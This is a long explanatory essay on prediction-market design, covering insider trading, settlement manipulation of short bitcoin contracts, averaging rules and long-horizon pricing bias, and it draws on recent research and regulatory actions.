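Traders who wait to reveal what they know do little harm to the final price if everyone does so before trading ends. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that this happens in every equilibrium for a broad class of contracts, which he calls separable. As the close approaches, the price converges to the value that traders would agree on if they pooled their information.

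The contract on two heads is separable because it pays in exactly one of the four possible combinations. A contract that pays if the two coins match is not separable. Alice and Bob each see only one coin, so each puts the chance of a match at 50%. At a price of 50 cents, neither has a reason to trade, although together they know the answer. No closing rule would help, and the operator would have to list a different contract, such as one on each coin.

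Ostrovsky's result applies as the close approaches, so the price a week earlier can still be far off. It also depends on what traders know and how they reason. Galanis and Mikhalishchev (2024) show that a contract can stop being separable after a small change in traders' private information. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that even separable contracts can fail to bring out traders' information when some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike uncertainty about the odds themselves. They found the same in an experiment, where the market maker's starting price also affected how much information came out.

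### Late bids and late bets

Bidders in online auctions respond to deadlines. Around 2000, eBay's auctions ended at a fixed time, while Amazon extended an auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels found that the last bid came in the final five minutes in about 40% of eBay's computer auctions and 59% of its antiques auctions, compared with about 3% of each on Amazon.

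eBay auctions ended at a fixed time, so a late bid left rivals no time to respond, while a late bid on Amazon extended the auction. Late bidding was also more common for antiques than for computers, which fits the theory because other people can infer from an expert's early bid that an antique is worth having. The two sites had different users and goods, but a later laboratory experiment by Dan Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth varied the ending rule and also found more late bidding when the end was fixed.

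Racetrack pools give informed bettors a stronger reason to wait, because every winning bet is paid at the final odds. In a $10,000 pool with $2,000 on one horse, each winning dollar returns $5, ignoring the track's cut. If a bettor who thinks the horse has a 30% chance of winning stakes $500, the return falls to $4.20, for an expected $1.26 per dollar bet. If others notice and add $1,000 on the same horse, the return falls to $3.29 and the bettor expects to lose about a cent per dollar. Betting in the last seconds prevents this by leaving others no time to respond.

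Peter Asch, Burton Malkiel and Richard Quandt (1982) found that late bets at an Atlantic City track were better informed, since the odds on eventual winners tended to shorten in the final minutes. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen showed that if informed bettors all wait until the last moment, nobody can react to what their bets reveal, and the final odds can underprice favourites.

Traders gain much less from waiting when event contracts trade on an order book. Someone who buys at 20 cents keeps that price whatever others do later, and profits sooner if they also buy. Someone who waits may lose the cheap contracts to another buyer. The traders tempted to wait are therefore mostly those whose information complements what others know, or who want to buy more than the book can supply at once.

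An exchange could still borrow Amazon's rule and keep a market open until the price has been steady for, say, ten minutes. That suits a question with no natural deadline, such as a company's internal forecast of next year's sales, but it can't work for a football match. The exchange would also need to set a minimum price move for extending trading, so that nobody could prolong it with one-dollar orders.

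### Closing at a random moment

Closing a market at a random time works like the shrinking payoffs that Chen and colleagues proposed. If the market has a 90% chance of staying open after each round, a profit that depends on trading one round later is worth 10% less on average, so traders gain less by delaying or bluffing.

In the coin example, a 10% chance that the market closes before Alice's second trade cuts her bluffing from a third of the time to about 27%, and a 50% chance cuts it to about 7%. But sometimes the market closes after she bluffs and before she can sell. With a 50% chance of closing, this would leave a worthless contract at 94 cents in about one in 120 markets, whereas with a fixed close the final price in this example is always right.

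A random close also excludes people who meant to trade honestly and any news that arrives afterwards. A market with a 90% chance of staying open each day has only a 35% chance of lasting ten days. The London Stock Exchange limits this problem by ending its closing auction at a random moment within a 30-second window. This is enough to deter people from aiming for the last second, which matters most when the closing price also decides a payment, but it doesn't deter someone who waits until the last hour.

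### How many orders remain near the end

If traders withdraw as the close approaches, a small order may be enough to move the final price. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, tested this with 30 billion order-book updates from Polymarket, recorded between February and April 2026. He measured depth, the quantity on offer at the ten best prices on each side, in 600 markets, the 100 with the most trading and 500 drawn at random.

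Dubach compared 322 markets and found that time to close had almost no effect on order book depth after allowing for each market's type, trading volume, length and price. The margin of error still allows a fall of about 13% in depth for each halving of the remaining time. Before these adjustments, a market with half as much time left had about 43% less depth, but markets near their close also tend to be short-lived ones, which never build up much depth.

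Dubach compared different markets at a single moment instead of following each one over time, so the result doesn't show whether a market thins out as its close approaches. Over half of the 600 markets were cryptocurrency markets, which have few insiders.

Price level affects trading costs more clearly. The median gap between the buying and selling prices was 4% of the price, about two cents, for contracts between 40 and 60 cents, and 18% for those under 10 cents. Many contracts fall below 10 cents as the outcome becomes clear, so correcting a longshot's price late in its life is expensive relative to its value.

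### When somebody already knows the answer

Closing before the event also stops some people who learn the result early from trading. A contract on a prize may attract almost no insiders for months, but within a day of the committee's vote they could make up half the trading. In the market-maker example from the first section, that would widen the gap between the two quotes to 50 cents. Bartlett and O'Hara cite Hyun Song Shin's (1991) result that a bookmaker stops taking bets when insiders become common enough.

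In January 2026, a new Polymarket account bought contracts on Nicolás Maduro losing power in Venezuela, placing its largest trades hours before a covert US operation to capture him became public. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) reports that the account paid $38,533, at about 7.4 cents a contract, and made $485,346. In April, federal prosecutors in New York charged an Army master sergeant with using classified information about a covert operation to buy event contracts, the first US criminal case of insider trading in a prediction market. A month later, the prosecutors and the CFTC brought parallel cases against a Google engineer over contracts on the company's unpublished search rankings.

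The Iran contract attracted similar trades. *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (Mitts and Ofir, 2026) describes six new accounts that together made about $1.2 million. One placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied a 17% chance.

Mitts and Ofir also screened more than 93,000 Polymarket markets from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each trader's position in each market on five features: its size compared with other people's bets, its size compared with the trader's own bets, its profit, how close it came to the event, and how far it leaned to one side. The screen flagged 210,718 positions, of which 69.9% made money, for a total profit of about $143 million.

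The win rate is weaker evidence of informed trading than it seems. Profit is one of the screen's five features, so the screen favours bets that won. Someone who buys at 74 cents should also win 74% of the time without special knowledge. Macey and Enriques point out that 75.03% of the flagged positions in resolved markets won, while the prices paid implied 74.35%.

The highest-scoring positions are harder to dismiss, because the top two groups made $171.8 million more than their prices implied, while the bottom two made $52.8 million less. Skilled analysts could also be among the top scorers. In the Columbia Law School interview *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading*, Mitts says the screen can't show whether any particular trader obtained information improperly.

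*Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (Anti-Corruption Data Collective, 2026) reports that bets on unlikely outcomes won 52% of the time in military markets, compared with 14% overall. But one surprise attack can settle many contracts at once, so the 52% may come from a few events.

### Market makers on Kalshi stayed

Bartlett and O'Hara tested whether informed traders drive market makers away. They divided the 478,167 Kalshi markets in their data into those about one company or person and those about broad quantities such as inflation or a share index. Few people have decisive private information about the broad quantities, but someone often has it about a particular person.

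In early February 2026, for example, fraternity members at the University of Miami heard about the Bezos family's Super Bowl plans from Jeff Bezos's stepson and traded on them. The contract on Bezos attending fell from about 70 cents to 30, and he did not attend.

Trades moved prices more in markets about one company or person than in broad markets, and the moves were almost entirely permanent, which suggests that the traders had real information. Yet market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in the narrow markets, compared with 0.82 cents in the broad ones. They gained an average of 16.34 cents on 63.4% of the narrow-market contracts and lost an average of 23.13 cents on the rest.

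Market makers profited from people who paid too much for Yes. In markets about one company or person, these buyers overpaid by enough to cover what the makers lost to insiders. So the danger Shin described hadn't appeared on Kalshi, at least on average. But an average over all trades can hide makers leaving in the last hours. Bartlett and O'Hara also found that one-sided trading predicted losses for makers in these markets. Makers can treat it as a warning to leave, and an exchange might use it as a signal to close early.

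### Should insiders be welcome?

Hanson has long argued that insiders should be allowed to trade, because a prediction market exists to reveal information the public lacks. Macey and Enriques develop the case by comparing event contracts with shares. Insider trading makes shares more expensive to trade, which raises the cost of capital for companies. An event contract finances nothing, so the market produces nothing of value to society except its price. A casual bettor who leaves because others know more loses some entertainment.

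The best example in Jindra and Golemac's *Should Prediction Markets Allow Trading On Nonpublic Info?* (2026) is the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize. They report that on the evening before the announcement, the price for María Corina Machado rose from 3.6 cents to more than 70 within 90 minutes. She won, and anyone who looked at the market that night learned something no public source could have told them.

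But the price was informative for only a few hours. If the contract had been open for 60 days, a correction 12 hours before the end would have made the price more accurate for less than 1% of that time. In the Maduro market, the insider's purchases had no noticeable effect on the price, so the insider took money from other traders without giving the public any information.

The bettors who leave may also matter more than Macey and Enriques acknowledge. They cite research by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who found that about 3% of Polymarket accounts, trading on public information across many markets, produce most of the platform's accuracy. The crowd supplies about 70% of the volume, and its losses pay these skilled traders for their research. If insiders drove the crowd away, the skilled traders would earn less and have less reason to do that research.

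Insiders seem to be rare so far. Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified 967 of 1.72 million accounts as likely insiders, and those accounts made 0.2% of trading volume. They looked for implausibly good records and suspicious timing, so they may have missed people who traded once on one secret. If these figures are roughly right, insiders do other traders little harm, but excluding them would also make the average price only slightly less accurate.

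Jindra and Golemac raise a different objection, that an insider with a position in the market may try to change the timing or content of an announcement. An official who wants more time to buy cheaply has a reason to delay the news. Trades on secret operations can also warn the other side, especially on a public blockchain. Macey and Enriques would leave existing law and the organisations that hold secrets to deal with their theft, and would have exchanges refuse contracts whose outcome a trader can influence.

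Closing trading earlier reduces all these problems without anyone having to identify insiders, but only if the exchange knows when the outcome will be decided. A Nobel contract could close before the committee's final vote. Machado's last price would then have been close to the public's estimate, which predicted the winner poorly but fairly reflected what outsiders knew. The Maduro contract ran until 31 January, and only people who knew about the raid could have chosen a closing time just before it.

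For a scheduled announcement, an exchange can also keep trading open and publish the price from a fixed earlier time as its forecast. One day before companies announced their earnings, prediction markets correctly forecast 78% of outcomes, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts, Gómez-Cram reports in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* A company's staff may know its earnings by then, so some of the markets' advantage may come from insiders trading. Comparing the markets' forecasts from before and after the company finished its accounts would help show how much.

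## Settling on a single moment or on an average

Unlike a Nobel committee's vote, the price of bitcoin depends on what people trade. On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if bitcoin ends a five-minute round at or above its starting price. A new round starts every five minutes, day and night. Until August, two readings of the bitcoin price decided the result, one at the start of the round and one at the end. Both came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges and passes them to blockchains.

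*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) presents evidence that some traders took a position in a contract and then traded bitcoin in the last seconds before settlement to make the contract pay out. Someone who pushes up the price of an event contract itself, as the Romney buyer did on Intrade, usually loses money to the traders who correct it. In the bitcoin contracts, the payout depends on the manipulated price, and the correction comes after settlement.

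### Buying the contract, then moving the price

Praveen Kumar and Duane Seppi analysed this strategy in 1992 for futures that settle in cash. It is profitable if the futures position gains more than the trades in the underlying asset cost. Dai and colleagues modelled the same idea with a prediction market and a spot market, where people trade the asset itself.

The contract pays if the closing spot price is above a set level, the strike. One trader on the spot market knows whether the asset is worth 1 above the strike or 1 below it. Others trade for unrelated reasons, and the dealer can't tell them apart from the informed trader. The manipulator knows nothing about the asset. First, either the manipulator or an ordinary buyer buys the contract. Then an ordinary order arrives on the spot market. Just before settlement there is time for one more spot order, which the manipulator can choose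 to place if they hold the contract. When the closing price is near the strike, a little random noise decides whether the contract pays, because one trader can't control everything that goes into the official reading.

In the worked example, the informed trader sends 30% of ordinary spot orders. An early purchase raises the price to 0.3 above the strike, and a manipulator who holds the contract does nothing because it will pay anyway. An early sale lowers the price to 0.3 below the strike, and the contract is about to expire worthless, but one purchase by the manipulator brings the price back close to the strike and gives the contract a fair chance of paying.

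The dealer knows that some late purchases come from a manipulator and carry no information, so the dealer raises the price less after each one. Without manipulators, a purchase after an early sale would bring the price back to the strike, and the contract would pay out half the time. With manipulators, the price stops 0.026 below the strike and the contract pays out 37% of the time. Across all possible sequences of orders, an ordinary buyer pays 50 cents for a contract that pays out 47% of the time.

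The dealer's caution makes the spot market more liquid, since late buyers get a lower price. It also makes the closing price less informative about the asset, because the manipulator's orders carry no information and replace orders that might have. The spot market also becomes more liquid in Kumar and Seppi's model, at the expense of uninformed holders of the derivative, but the price stays as informative as before.

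The manipulator in the example makes only about 4% of the contract purchases and earns about 4.9 cents on each. Pushing more often would move the price less each time, because the dealer would give less weight to late purchases. A manipulator who ignored this would keep entering until the profit was gone.

About 73% of the ordinary buyers' loss goes to the dealer on the prediction market. Another 20% pays for the manipulator's pushes on the spot price and ends up in the spot market, and the remaining 7% is the manipulator's profit. The dealer gains because the contract sells for 50 cents but is worth about 48 on average across both kinds of buyer. Competition can't bring the price down to 48 cents for both sides of the bet, because anyone could then buy the pair for 96 cents and collect $1.

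Longer contracts are safer in this model. A push matters only if the price is near the strike in the final seconds, and each earlier order is another chance for the price to move away. With one ordinary order before the final seconds, a push can decide the result 50% of the time. This falls to 15% with ten orders and 7% with twenty.

### The last ten seconds on Binance

To find out whether anyone was doing this, Dai and colleagues studied trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Chainlink's reading draws on many exchanges, but arbitrageurs keep prices on those exchanges close together. Binance's price finished on the same side of the strike as the official result in about 85% of rounds.

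Researchers measured net order flow, the difference between purchases and sales, in each ten-second slice of a round. They compared July to early October 2025, before Polymarket launched any of these short bitcoin contracts, with the eight weeks after the five-minute launch. Relative to the rest of the round, net flow in the last ten seconds rose by about 50%. Bitcoin's price also moved about 15% more in those seconds. About a tenth of that move reversed in the next ten seconds, which had not happened in the 2025 period and would not be expected if news had caused the move.

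Something else might have changed in February, so comparing rounds within the same eight weeks gives better evidence. In about 6% of them, a contract on a rise in bitcoin cost between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left, so a small push to bitcoin's price could still decide the result. The final surge in order flow was 3.9 times as large in these rounds as in the others, and about a quarter of the price move reversed. The quantity on offer near the current price was about 19% higher on Binance, as the model predicts, and 64% lower on Polymarket. Polymarket's makers had good reason to withdraw, since anyone buying from them then might be about to push bitcoin's price.

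Dai and colleagues then picked out the 1,613 rounds, a tenth of the total, with the most net order flow in the last ten seconds relative to the rest of the round. That late flow averaged $1.7 million, compared with $68,000 in ordinary rounds. These rounds were more common overnight and at weekends, when the same money moves the price further. When one side cost 90 cents or more just before the end and the late flow ran against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary rounds. At those rates, the average squared error of a 95-cent price is about 0.31 when the late flow runs against it and 0.01 in ordinary rounds.

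The 34% figure is weaker evidence of intent than it seems, because a large late purchase moves the price whoever makes it, and large orders often accompany news. In 300 of the 604 nearly decided rounds, the late flow backed the side already winning, which would gain the manipulator in the model nothing. Some of the 1,613 rounds therefore probably contain ordinary large trades. The quick reversals and the concentration in undecided rounds are harder to explain as ordinary trading.

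Polymarket's fifteen-minute bitcoin contract, launched in October 2025, settled on the same kind of single reading. Because trading programs tend to act at round times anyway, Dai and colleagues compared quarter-hour marks with other five-minute marks before and after the launch. The contract added about 7% to order flow in the last ten seconds, but they found no detectable effect on the size of price moves and no reversal. This fits the prediction that longer contracts are safer, but the test covers the four months before the five-minute contract existed, when fewer traders may have thought of the trick.

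### Who made the money

Polymarket's trades are on a public blockchain, so Dai and colleagues could calculate the profit of each of the 243,155 wallets that traded the contract. They classed a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five of the 1,613 rounds and made a total of at least $2,000 in them. The 821 wallets that qualified made $8.2 million in those rounds and roughly broke even in the rest. Retail traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million in the same 1,613 rounds.

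This method infers manipulation from profit, and nobody has matched a Polymarket wallet to the account that traded on Binance. A rule that selects winners will also select lucky traders, who would break even in other rounds too. The total also depends on the thresholds, ranging from $4.1 million to $10.0 million across the twenty combinations Dai and colleagues tried.

The $8.2 million also leaves out Polymarket's fees and the cost of the trades on Binance. It comes to $5,096 per round, or about 0.3% of the average $1.7 million in late flow. Buying that much bitcoin and selling it again, with a 0.1% fee on each trade, would cost about $3,400. So the strategy is profitable only for people who can trade bitcoin very cheaply, and their true profit is smaller than $8.2 million.

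The main innocent explanation is hedging. A market maker who has sold contracts on a rise loses if bitcoin rises, and can offset the risk by buying bitcoin. Dai and colleagues give three reasons why this doesn't fit:

- When one side costs more than 90 cents, a small move in bitcoin barely changes the contract's value, so a maker has almost nothing to hedge. Yet these are rounds in which the late flow often reversed the result.
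- In rounds with a late upward push, the makers' exposure built up steadily over the five minutes. Net buying on Binance was still close to zero 215 seconds in, and then about $1.7 million arrived in the last ten seconds.
- The makers were short only about 1,350 contracts, so the most they could lose was about $1,400.

The last point is the most convincing, because a $1.7 million purchase would add far more risk than it removed. By the end of such rounds, the wallets classed as manipulators held about 8,800 contracts that paid out if the price rose, which is also small compared with the purchase. But a manipulator needs the price to move only until the settlement price is read, and can sell the bitcoin seconds later.

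The model's claim that the prediction-market dealer gains most of what ordinary buyers lose has less support. Real market makers lost money in the heavily pushed rounds and earned $3.1 million in the others. Those earnings may include the gain the model predicts, but makers would also have earned the ordinary spread.

### The switch to a one-minute average

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 7 August Polymarket switched from settling on single price readings to settling on the average price over the last 30 seconds, and a week later it extended that period to 60 seconds. It also began using an average for the starting price.

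Suppose bitcoin is 0.03% below the starting price, and a trader who bet on a rise pushes it up by 0.06% for the last ten seconds. With a single reading, bitcoin finishes 0.03% above the starting price and the trader wins. With a 60-second average, the push counts for only ten of the 60 seconds and adds 0.06% × 10/60, or 0.01%. The average is still 0.02% below the starting price, so the trader loses.

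To have the same effect as before, the trader would need to make a push six times as large or keep it up for the whole minute. If every extra dollar of buying moves the price by the same amount and the price then falls back, the loss grows with the square of the push's size, so a push six times as large would cost 36 times as much. Holding the price up for a full minute is also expensive, because other traders have time to sell.

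The table compares how often the less likely side won the five-minute contract in rounds where heavy late flow on Binance supported it and in ordinary rounds. Dai and colleagues took the price ten seconds before the end in the first period and 60 seconds before the end, when the averaging starts, in the second.

| Price of the likelier side | Heavy late flow, Feb–Apr | Ordinary rounds, Feb–Apr | Heavy late flow, Aug–Oct | Ordinary rounds, Aug–Oct |
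|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60 cents | 65.4% | 41.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70 cents | 68.3% | 29.1% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80 cents | 54.3% | 17.7% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90 cents | 54.4% | 8.7% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100 cents | 34.2% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

The extra order flow in the last ten seconds, relative to 2025, was 30% in the 79 days before the switch and 13% in the 79 days after the 60-second rule began. It no longer moved bitcoin's price measurably, and the reversal disappeared. Publicity about the study may have deterred some manipulators, and the data can't separate that effect from the new rule's. But publicity wouldn't explain why the large late trades that still happened stopped deciding results.

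The fall in profits is less informative, because lucky traders would also have stopped winning. In the 79 days before the switch, 921 wallets met the manipulator rule and made $7.4 million in heavily pushed rounds. In the 79 days after, the same wallets made $8,000 in such rounds. A better test would pick wallets by their profits in one month and follow them into the next, with the old settlement rule still in force.

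The new data allow a rough estimate of how much luck matters. Dai and colleagues applied the manipulator rule again after the switch, this time to rounds with the heaviest flow over the whole last minute. It selected 184 wallets that made $1.1 million in those rounds but even more in ordinary rounds, so they had no special advantage when the flow was heavy. If that $1.1 million reflects luck and ordinary skill, the same causes could explain about a sixth of the earlier $7.4 million, or about a quarter after allowing for the lower trading volume, which would leave most of the earlier profit unexplained.

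Dai and colleagues also checked whether manipulators had started to spread their trades over the full minute. A small amount of order flow did move earlier, but no more in undecided rounds than in others.

### What an average costs

The average made the contract harder to explain. Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, shows the wording of a bitcoin contract from mid-August. The contract compares bitcoin's starting price with the average price "of the time range specified in the title", which sounds like an average over the whole round. The actual window of 60 seconds appears only in the name of the Chainlink data feed. Someone who bets that bitcoin will rise can now lose even if it is above the starting price at the final second.

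Trading per round fell from about $35,600 before the switch to $22,600 after it. The 921 wallets account for less than a fifth of that fall, and the rest may have nothing to do with the rule. But the rule may have put off some people who enjoyed betting on the final seconds, which now matter much less. The share of rounds still priced between 40 and 60 cents with ten seconds left fell from 4.0% to 0.4%, because five sixths of the average is now fixed by that point.

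A one-minute average adds no delay if it covers the minute before the close. A longer average must either include older prices or delay payment. Take a contract on whether a commodity will end the year above $108, settled on its average price in December. If the commodity trades at $100 until the 15th and $110 afterwards, the average is about $105 and the contract pays nothing, although the year ended above $108. Starting the average on 31 December would avoid this, but holders would wait another month for their money.

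The averaging formula matters as much as the length of the window. Kalshi's trimmed average discards the highest 12 and the lowest 12 of its 60 one-second prices, so a ten-second push has no effect if the price is otherwise steady. A 20-second push moves the average by 22% of the push's size, compared with 33% in a plain average. But a 40-second push moves it by 78%, compared with 67%, so trimming protects against short pushes while making long ones more effective.

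An exchange could also settle on a single reading taken at a random moment in the last minute. A ten-second push on the price would have a one-in-six chance of covering that moment. If bitcoin's distance from the strike is evenly distributed, the push changes the result about as often as it would under a plain average. But a push too small to move the average across the strike sometimes succeeds with a random reading.

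An average of trade prices needs a rule for how much each trade counts. If every trade counted equally, a manipulator could gain influence by splitting one order into a hundred small ones. In *Robust Benchmark Design* (2021), Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak studied benchmarks built from the trades of people who profit from moving them. They showed that when the administrator can't prevent splitting, the best linear, unbiased formula weights each price by the amount traded. CME Group, a large US futures exchange, uses such an average over the final 30 seconds or minute for its hourly event contracts.

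### Outcomes that one person controls

Averaging limits manipulation that is short compared with the averaging window, but not manipulation by a trader who controls the outcome throughout. A referee who holds a contract on the next foul call can decide it alone, but has little influence over a contract on the total number of fouls in a league's season, because that total also depends on hundreds of other officials' decisions. Counting how often a politician uses a certain word over ten speeches instead of one doesn't make the contract harder to manipulate, because the same person gives all ten.

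The profit from rigging an outcome depends on the size of the position and the cost of the act. Suppose a speechwriter can add a word to a speech, and the contract on that word costs 5 cents. An $850 stake buys 17,000 contracts and makes a profit of $16,150. At 50 cents, the same stake makes $850. A cap on stakes therefore protects least against manipulation when the event is unlikely and easy to bring about.

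Mithun Chakraborty and Sanmay Das have modelled markets in which traders can later influence the outcome, for instance by voting on it. A trader can profit either by predicting the result or by changing it, and other traders have to allow for both. The price is then partly a forecast of what contract holders will do.

Several times in 2026, US regulators have singled out contracts that a single person can influence. Regulatory Oversight's *CFTC Issues New Guidance for Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the CFTC's Division of Market Oversight sent Staff Advisory Letter 26-08 to all licensed exchanges on 12 March. The letter's examples, which InGame quotes, include contracts on injuries to individual players, unsportsmanlike conduct, fights between players and decisions by officials. Akin Gump's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains that the letter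 suggests exchanges share information with sports leagues and rely on official data, but adds no new legal duties. Two weeks earlier, the CFTC's enforcement staff had drawn attention to two insider-trading cases that a US exchange had brought against its own traders, both involving contracts of this kind.

In September the CFTC warned exchanges about "mention markets". Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks* reports that the warning covers bets on the words a person uses, the people they deal with and the events they go to. The agency told exchanges to address the heightened risk of manipulation before listing these contracts. In November it went further and issued an order stopping Kalshi's contracts on Donald Trump's words.

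Official data and trade monitoring help to catch a speechwriter afterwards, but they don't reduce how much the speechwriter can win. An exchange could do that by capping winnings instead of stakes. With an $850 cap on winnings, the speechwriter could buy only about 895 contracts at 5 cents. Someone who thought the contract overpriced could buy about 17,000 No contracts at 95 cents, compared with about 895 under an $850 cap on stakes. This would make it easier to correct the price of an unlikely event. But they would have to risk about $16,000 to win $850, so the rule would be a poor fit for an exchange that uses its limit to keep betting small.

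## Long waits and the cost of locked-up money

A trader who buys 17,000 No contracts at 95 cents stakes $16,150 to win $850. That may be a good trade if the contract settles next week. If it settles in five years, the same money in an account paying 4% a year would earn about $3,500, so even someone who knows the event won't happen has no reason to buy.

### Prices that nobody has a reason to correct

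Suppose a well-informed trader knows that an event has probability q, can earn an annual return r elsewhere, and must wait T years for the payment, including any delay from a dispute after the event. In T years, a dollar invested elsewhere grows to (1 + r)^T dollars.

A Yes contract costs p and pays q on average, so it beats the other investment only if q is more than p × (1 + r)^T. A No contract costs 1 − p and pays 1 − q on average, so it needs 1 − q to be more than (1 − p) × (1 + r)^T. The trader therefore leaves the price alone anywhere between

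q / (1 + r)^T and 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, the market takes five years to resolve, and money earns 4% a year elsewhere. A dollar invested elsewhere grows to about $1.217 over that time, so neither side of the bet beats that return on average when the price is between 8.2 cents (0.10/1.217) and 26.0 cents (1 − 0.90/1.217). With the same wait and return, an event that will never happen can trade at up to 17.8 cents.

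| Time to settlement | 10% event, 4% return elsewhere | Impossible event, 4% return elsewhere | 10% event, 10% return elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10.0 to 10.3 cents | up to 0.3 cents | 9.9 to 10.7 cents |
| 1 year | 9.6 to 13.5 cents | up to 3.8 cents | 9.1 to 18.2 cents |
| 2 years | 9.2 to 16.8 cents | up to 7.5 cents | 8.3 to 25.6 cents |
| 5 years | 8.2 to 26.0 cents | up to 17.8 cents | 6.2 to 44.1 cents |

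At a given return and horizon, the range has the same width for every event, but the true probability's position within it varies. With a 4% annual return and a five-year horizon, the range is 17.8 cents wide. A 50% event can trade from 41.1 to 58.9 cents, so the price can be equally wrong in either direction. For an unlikely event, nearly all of the range is above the true probability.

The calculation assumes a trader who cares only about the average return and holds the contract to the end. Cautious traders want extra return for the risk, which widens the range.

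Fees also widen the range. Kalshi's trading fee is 7% of p × (1 − p) per contract, or about 1.3 cents at a price of 26 cents. Including it widens the five-year range to 7.7–27.4 cents. For a one-month contract, the fee matters more than the wait, widening the range from 10.0–10.3 cents to 9.4–11.0 cents.

A position limit caps a trader's total return without changing the return on each dollar, so it matters when finding the right probability takes work. Suppose that work takes $100 worth of a trader's time. With an $850 limit, the trader can't earn back that $100 on the five-year contract until the price falls to 7.4 cents or rises to 33.8 cents. With a $3,500 limit, the thresholds are 8.0 and 28.1 cents.

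### Why distant prices lean towards 50%

The range shows which errors can last, but not which will occur. In *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, Page and Clemen (2013) worked out who stays in the market when traders disagree and dislike waiting.

Suppose a five-year contract trades at 20 cents and everyone can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Buying Yes beats that return only for people who put the chance above 24.3%, and buying No only for people who put it below 2.7%. Optimists whose estimates are up to four points above the price therefore stay out, as do sceptics whose estimates are up to 17 points below it. If beliefs cluster around a low probability, more sceptics than optimists stay out and the price rises. For a likely event, the same process lowers the price.

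Antweiler (2012) reached the same conclusion with an earlier model based on the return on each side, as Maresca (2026) explains in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* A contract worth 20 cents and priced at 18 gives a buyer of Yes a return of 11.1%. A contract worth 18 cents and priced at 20 gives a buyer of No only 2.5%, because No costs 80 cents. Both prices are wrong by two cents, but traders have much more reason to correct the one that is too low.

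### Accuracy at different horizons

Page and Clemen tested their prediction on 512,612 trades in 1,787 markets on Intrade, most of them about sports or politics. They grouped markets that depended on the same event, such as one election, and drew ten trades at random from each group so that a few heavily traded races would not decide the result.

Contracts that traded at 20 cents paid out 15.3% of the time, and those at 80 cents paid out 87.4%. In political markets, the figures were 10.9% and 92.8%. The bias was stronger in trades made more than 100 days before the end, as the theory predicts.

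A 4% return elsewhere is too small to explain errors of this size. The average market lasted about 205 days. For an event with a 15.3% chance to stay priced at 20 cents that long, the traders who could correct the price would have to require a return of about 10.7% a year. Page and Clemen found much the same when they studied the first half of the markets and tested a simple rule on the second half, buying above 50 cents and selling below. The rule returned 9.55% on average, and the gain disappeared only for a trader who discounted future money at 25% a year.

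Some traders may want a high return for locking up their money. Page and Clemen point out that a skilled trader who makes 2% on each trade earns more than 10% from five trades in a row, and gives that up by keeping the money in one contract. People who enjoy betting also lose the chance to bet again. But the model can't explain every trade in the data. At a 5% interest rate, nobody interested only in profit should pay more than 95 cents for a contract with a year to run, yet people did. They may have been gambling for fun or trying to influence the price.

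Traders may also know less about distant events, but that wouldn't by itself make 20-cent contracts pay out 15% of the time, because forecasts based on little information can still be well calibrated.

*Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* covers far more markets, with 210,608 contracts on Kalshi and 218,000 on Polymarket up to the end of 2025. It measures bias with a slope, which is the power to which a price's odds must be raised to correct the price. A slope of 1 means the price needs no correction, and a slope above 1 means it is too close to 50%. With a slope of 1.83, a price of 70 cents corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

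The table shows the slopes on Kalshi at three times before the close. The last column applies each slope to a price of 20 cents, ignoring any general bias towards Yes or No.

| Subject | Last hour | 2 days to 1 week | Over a month | What 20 cents means over a month out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.04 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.12 | 1.36 | 13% |
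| Finance | 0.96 | 1.07 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 21% |

Sports fits the theory best, since its prices are nearly right a week before the close and badly compressed more than a month out. Politics fits poorly because its prices are just as compressed two to seven days out, when waiting at 4% costs less than a tenth of a cent. Something other than locked-up money must cause most of the political bias. The study suggests that strong opposing convictions may keep political prices near the middle, but it can't test that. Polymarket's political prices are also compressed, with an average slope of 1.45.

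Even in sports, the wait alone can't produce a gap this large unless traders want high returns. If traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere, the wait would have to be about three and a half years to keep an event with an 8% chance priced at 20 cents.

The data are limited where long waits matter most. The study's longest time category is "over one month", so a contract with five weeks to run counts the same as one with two years. The study leaves out prices below 5 and above 95 cents, where waiting deters one side of the market most. It has no category for technology or AI, and it measures time until trading closes instead of until payment. After allowing for the many trades that depend on the same event, the study attributes about half of the variation in its slopes to noise.

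*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) also finds that bias in sports markets changes systematically as the close approaches. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, find that bias changes in contracts on a day's highest temperature too. Unlikely temperatures were overpriced mainly when the close was further away. In the last 1 to 12 hours, the larger error was that favourites were overpriced. Waiting costs produce the opposite error, but the finding fits the weather slope of 0.69 in Kalshi's last hour.

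### Interest on open positions

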